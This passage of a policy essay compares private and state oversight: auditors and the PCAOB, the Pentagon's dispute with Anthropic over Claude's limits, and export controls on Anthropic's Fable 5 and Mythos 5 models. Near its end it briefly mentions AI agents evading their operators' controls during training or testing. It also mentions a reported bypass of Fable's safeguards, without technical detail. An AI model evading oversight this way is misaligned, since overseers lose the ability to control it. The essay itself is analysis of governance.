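An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays for the audit. In 1977, as members of Congress threatened to regulate the profession, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up peer review. Every three years, each participating firm that audited public companies had another firm examine its work. A Public Oversight Board financed by the profession monitored the process, and the SEC largely relied on it.

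The large audit firms had little reason to review each other harshly, because a firm that criticised a rival might face an unfriendly reviewer later. None of them ever failed a review. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. A month later, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by Deloitte.

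The oversight board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, complaining that the SEC's chairman and the accounting firms had planned its replacement without consulting it. Congress might still have settled for modest reform, but in June WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to about $3.8 billion of false accounting. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later.

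The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its main tasks are to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect firms and discipline them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). No more than two of its five members may be accountants. The board is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes and let the SEC remove its members at will. Most of its funding comes from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects.

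In 2025, though there had been no new audit scandal, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills.

The SEC then used its existing powers to change the PCAOB's leadership and budget. The chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, which was 9.4 percent less than the year before and cut the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC also appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at Ernst and Young, one of the largest audit firms.

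Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' quality control systems. The SEC approved an amended rule for this purpose on 2 November 2026 (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Such inspections may catch the causes of bad work earlier, but a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and still accept a client's false figures. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

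The SEC may also be taking over some of the board's enforcement. In March 2026 it advertised for managers to lead a new group that would investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC could replace the board as the main enforcer against auditors. An SEC official had complained that audit firms drag out the board's cases, which the law keeps confidential until they end.

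But the board still enforces its rules. On 30 September 2026 a federal court rejected a challenge by two anonymous auditors facing disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board moved to revoke the registrations of 97 audit firms, which *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon 2026) calls the largest mass revocation in the board's history. The board also created five new enforcement units (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

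Power over auditors has therefore moved towards the state twice, for different reasons. In 2002 Congress wanted stricter supervision than the profession had provided. In 2025 and 2026 the SEC tightened its control over the board while trying to make regulation cheaper and less burdensome, so centralisation can lead to lighter rules as well as stricter ones.

### Why the results differed

The table sets out the four powers in each industry.

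| Industry | Who set the rules | Who tested | Who could block | Who heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical firms under Responsible Care | The trade association | Companies themselves, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Nobody under the programme, though the association could expel members | Companies had no penalties to appeal |
| Nuclear operators | The NRC, with further standards from INPO | The NRC and INPO | The NRC | The NRC and federal courts |
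| Brokers | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA and the SEC | FINRA and the SEC | A FINRA panel, the SEC and federal courts |
| Auditors before 2002 | Mostly the profession | Other audit firms | The SEC and state licensing boards | The courts |
| Auditors since 2002 | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | The PCAOB | The PCAOB and the SEC | The SEC and federal courts |

The power to expel members matters only if they need to belong. A chemical company could leave its association and go on making chemicals, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA usually has to close because Congress made membership compulsory. INPO came closest to having a strong private penalty, through the nuclear operators' insurer, but it too relied on a federal regulator, the NRC, when a company resisted.

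Companies have a reason to watch one another when one company's failure can hurt them all, but the strength of that reason depends on what they share. Nuclear operators shared liability for an accident as well as a bad reputation. Chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, which they could protect through publicity as well as through cleaner factories. Auditors also suffered from one another's scandals, but a large firm could win clients from a disgraced rival. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients moved to rival firms, including those that had reviewed its work.

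A public overseer is of little use if it depends on the private body for its information. The SEC already had authority over auditors before 2002, but it had no regular inspections of its own with which to check the favourable peer reviews. The NRC, by contrast, kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and the auditors' failure is evidence that those who impose the penalties need to be both independent of the industry and well informed about it.

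The timing of a scandal also seems to matter. Three Mile Island and Bhopal happened before INPO and Responsible Care existed, so the industries could present them as the solution. Enron and WorldCom discredited auditors' peer review, which was already 24 years old. The Nasdaq scandal also discredited the brokers' association, but its overseer could reform it, and investors had mostly lost small amounts on each trade. Enron's employees had lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings, which made a new law much easier to pass.

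Four industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since INPO had several advantages at once. Frontier AI developers share only some of those advantages. There are few developers, and a disaster at one could bring regulation on all of them, but they compete hard and have no mutual insurer that can charge a careless member more. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep releasing models. To give a private AI body a penalty like FINRA's, Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory, and the Alpine ruling suggests that a public agency would then need to review an expulsion before it took effect. That agency would need enough technical staff of its own to recognise when the private body was wrong.

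## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. The government acted as a customer rather than a regulator. No law obliged Anthropic to sell to the military, and no agency claimed the power to approve or ban Claude for the public. But when Anthropic refused, the government went beyond taking its business elsewhere and tried to make other companies stop dealing with Anthropic. The courts then had to decide how far the government may go when a supplier refuses its terms.

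### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

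In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

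Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

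The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. It clearly covers making a steel mill fill army orders first. It was less clear that the act could make Anthropic sell on terms it had rejected, since the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders usually let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Changing the contract also would not change how the model behaves. If Claude's training made it refuse a task, Anthropic might have had to train a new model, and an order to create a product goes further than an order to deliver an existing one. The government never carried out its threat to use the act, so no court has ruled on it.

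Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred every military supplier, even a caterer, from using Claude for any part of its business.

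Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The case for each side

Voters elect the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, but they did not elect Amodei. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may serve, the military would have to fight under many companies' separate rules. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company to ask for an exception. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise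 the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He justified his two exceptions differently. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Manufacturers routinely warn customers about what their products cannot safely do, and Anthropic probably knew more about Claude's errors than the Pentagon did. His main argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. An AI company has no special authority on that question, although Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

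The surveillance exception therefore involved more political judgement than the weapons exception. This affects how much weight the Pentagon should have given Anthropic's advice, but not whether Anthropic could refuse to sell. The government can insist on deciding how to fight, but that does not entitle it to a particular company's product, and Anthropic is not entitled to the government's money. The courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

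### Why one company's refusal achieved little

Hours after the Pentagon announced that it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. OpenAI said that its contract allowed all lawful uses but included protections against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. If those protections restrict the military beyond existing law, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, but if they only restate the law, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's position. Amodei took the second view, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information published.

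A single developer's refusal cannot keep frontier AI out of a military programme if a capable rival will take the contract instead. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. All the leading developers could have jointly insisted on the same two limits, but each would have had a reason to drop them, and antitrust law might have prevented an agreement.

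Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Trade associations representing government contractors filed another, but neither group could refuse a Pentagon contract on a developer's behalf.

Even so, Claude was not easy to replace. The Pentagon gave itself months to remove it and kept negotiating after announcing the ban. In April Anthropic presented Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A company that is hard to replace has bargaining power, but the government also has more reason to compel it, as the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act suggests.

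### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations went to different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under Section 4713, which covers federal purchasing generally, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic challenged the designation under the narrower Section 3252 in a California court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It filed both cases on 9 March.

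| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be the source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

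On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the United States was by then at war with Iran, and the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, so the two courts had not contradicted each other.

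Lin gave her final judgment in August. The government had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, which said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

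She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that Section 3252 deals with covert attacks by adversaries, not open disagreements over contract terms. The law requires the Pentagon to explain why milder measures would not work, and it had not done so. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

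Lin also thought that threatening to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The objection holds if officials feared sabotage, since it would make little sense to compel a suspected saboteur to supply the military. It is weaker if they feared depending on a company that might withhold its product, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. But the government had to show the risk described in the law, and unreliability does not necessarily imply a risk of sabotage.

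A month later the government won the other case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. According to National Law Review, the majority held that such training can count as manipulating a product even if the supplier means well. The question under Section 4713 was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract.

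Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law&Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

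The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two laws' different wording explains much of the difference in result. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a major reason for the government's actions, including the Section 3252 designation. The appeals court attributed the Section 4713 designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The Pentagon had issued both designations at the same time over the same dispute.

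The appeals court's reading could affect every AI supplier, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk and conclude that milder measures were not reasonably available, but good intentions are no defence for a developer that disagrees with it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's complaint that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor.

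Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked for that appeal to wait until the D.C. Circuit rules.

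### What the courts stopped

The two judgments left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and to forbid contractors from using it in Pentagon work. As long as Lin's judgment stands, other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers. The courts therefore prevented the government from turning a dispute over one contract into a much wider boycott.

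The injunction also came after some of the damage was done. It took almost four weeks, and in that time more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court. The government pointed to later reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave these little weight because the injunction was already in force by then.

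Of the four powers, rule-setting moved most clearly to the state, but only for military use. Before 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on the rules, but the Pentagon now requires the same broad permission from every supplier. The Pentagon already tested models before using them and could refuse to buy them. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can also stop its contractors from using a model in Pentagon work. Appeals go to the federal courts, which can overrule the Pentagon, unlike anyone in the voluntary arrangement. None of this gave the government control over which models Anthropic released to the public, a question the government took up in June when it applied export controls to two of the company's models.

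### Shares, subsidies and nationalisation

A state can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it, without regulating it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake brought little formal control. Intel may still find it hard to ignore a shareholder that also awards contracts and decides export licences.

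The government gained more formal power over US Steel in June 2025, although it invested nothing. As a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel, the government took a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could hypothetically let the president block the release of new models without a licensing law. State investors own small parts of some AI developers, but such shareholdings do not normally let their owners stop a release. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and France's public investment bank has invested in the French developer Mistral.

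Governments can influence companies by attaching conditions to subsidies. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, companies that accepted grants for American chip factories had to limit their expansion in China for ten years. A company can avoid such conditions by refusing the money, at least until its plans depend on it. Intel was already relying on its grants when the government converted them into a purchase of Intel shares.

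Nationalisation of AI laboratories is still only a proposal in the United States, and many plans described that way stop short of government ownership. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans across all fields. Under its plan, the government would fund leading companies through long contracts, and the companies would stay in private hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028, largely because private laboratories could not protect it from foreign spies. He expected companies to join more or less willingly, as defence contractors do.

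Seizing an AI developer outright would probably require an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners, and the leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

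Supporters of a state takeover argue that it would end the race between American companies and give one body the power to stop dangerous work. That would solve the collective action problem within the United States, but not between the United States and China. A takeover would also put the people who set limits on a model under the same authority as the people who want to use it. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, the dispute over the two exceptions would have been internal. Amodei could have resigned, but no independent supplier could have taken the Pentagon to court and made it defend its claims about how Claude works.

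## Pre-release review and the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went further than it had in the Pentagon dispute and cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release and disclaimed any licensing scheme. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the demand after 18 days.

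### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set the first limits itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to a few organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It also committed $100 million to help them.

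This was a private licensing system. Anthropic decided who could use the model, and a hospital or foreign bank that it left out had nobody to appeal to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded this caution and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. Two months later, the American government found a way to block such a release. Anthropic's control was also imperfect, since unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks.

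The White House asked Anthropic to limit wider access to the model before officials had any formal process for influencing who could use it. Anthropic still expanded the programme, announcing on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to the copy of its website in Robelk's *Fable 5 is gone from model lists*.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it.

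### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to lead the work and consult others, including NIST, which houses CAISI.

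A developer would first ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out or prevent cyber-attacks. If the model counted, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The review would therefore come before even a limited release like Project Glasswing. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).

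The order gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, a central role in testing that had previously belonged to CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considered this a significant choice. Classified tests are harder for attackers to learn from and for developers to game, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike. Another weakness, noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that major developers could decline to take part.

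One clause of Trump's order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause preserved the powers that Congress had already given to departments, and a third said that the order created no rights enforceable in court. So Anthropic could not have used the order to resist a demand made under export law.

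### The letter of 12 June

On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Commerce acted two days later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person here means, roughly, a foreign organisation or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered both a customer in Beijing and a Canadian on a temporary visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

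Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter, wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Lutnick did not explain why he believed this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

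Anthropic switched off both models for all users, although Lutnick had not told it to disconnect Americans. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that it had 90 minutes to act. Its other models stayed available. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving its American customers.

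The complaint against Fable had come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The company took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks also said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including a rival's, could find the same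 flaws.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, removing Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no technical evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. When asked who had made the assessment, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports CAISI's view fairly, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified such an abrupt order.

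Anthropic had also spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and the British AI Security Institute, but this did not prevent the export controls.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials can watch a short list of known organisations more easily than the general public. Lutnick now decided who could use Mythos, as Anthropic had in April. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

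On 30 June he wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government withdrew the controls in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to quickly report serious bypasses of those safeguards and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work Anthropic had done with CAISI since 2024.

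The dispute also showed that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, so nobody could say in advance what would justify a recall. Although the government had shown that it could block a model, it left companies to draft the standard for judging when that would be reasonable. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

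### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Quartz put the first group at 20 partners. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It said it had agreed because this was the quickest route to a wide release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

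GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, but a White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official was legally right, because OpenAI had received a request, not an order. However, Altman had just watched Commerce take his main rival's best models off the market, so he could see the risk of refusing.

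The two companies' experiences also suggest that cooperation had some value. OpenAI waited 13 days between its limited and public releases and avoided a recall. Anthropic released Fable publicly straight away, and it was then unavailable for 18 days. But the models and the officials' concerns differed, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by waiting.

### Can export law reach a chatbot?

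Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and its own regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It can notify a company of such a licence requirement in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately without a published rule. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

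The main legal difficulty is whether a company exports a model when it uses the model to answer questions from abroad. Anthropic would clearly be sending something abroad if it copied Fable's weights to a computer in Paris, but when a user there types a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer is sent. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

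Commerce could reply that access to a model can leak the technology behind it. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this risk would be enough to make access an export. Under Commerce's rules, giving object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export to that person's country, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers an export if the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code one.

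Rozenshtein discusses a more promising argument for the government. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But that argument would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Commerce controlled all foreign use of the models, including help with a school essay. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

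The letter's geographical reach is another weakness. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries such as China and Russia, but Commerce used it to restrict access even for Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Rozenshtein had found the government's authority "plausible", but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Commerce would have a much stronger case for controlling the models' weights than their ordinary use.

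On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked, among other things, whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the statute requires, and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that applies to licences.

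The courts may not settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge has little left to strike down. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce from much of the judicial review that agencies usually face, so a challenger may have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A developer that received a similar letter would have to negotiate or stay offline during a lawsuit it might lose.

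Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce clarify future controls by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer knows when it might need a licence. This would at least treat companies alike, though it would not settle whether remote access is an export.

### What customers and allies lost

Businesses and researchers lost both models without a transition period. Some had been using Mythos to repair the weaknesses that officials feared attackers would exploit. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls in an open letter dated 14 June, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They also wanted a new process for assessing AI risks.

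Foreign organisations waited longest for Mythos. The approval of 26 June covered American organisations, and when the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners. A bank outside the United States could therefore lose a defensive tool because of a decision its own government had no part in. Even Britain, whose institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, had no formal say in whether Fable stayed available.

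CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The first claim is plausible, but an 18-day shutdown can explain only a little of the Chinese gains. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on 16 July, so it must have been in development well before June. The shutdown did give foreign customers a reason to keep an alternative that Washington could not switch off, a response that Farrell and Newman's account of chokepoints predicts. Washington cannot use export controls on American companies to recall weights that a Chinese company has already published.

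### Review since July

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework did prevent this, the British institute could lose access it had negotiated.

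Anthropic still releases models under the two-tier system it set up for Fable and Mythos. On 1 September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has since put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether these releases followed it.

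CAISI, which NIST renamed CAISSI in the autumn when the government adopted the term "super intelligence", is still involved in this work. With the NSA and CISA, it published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

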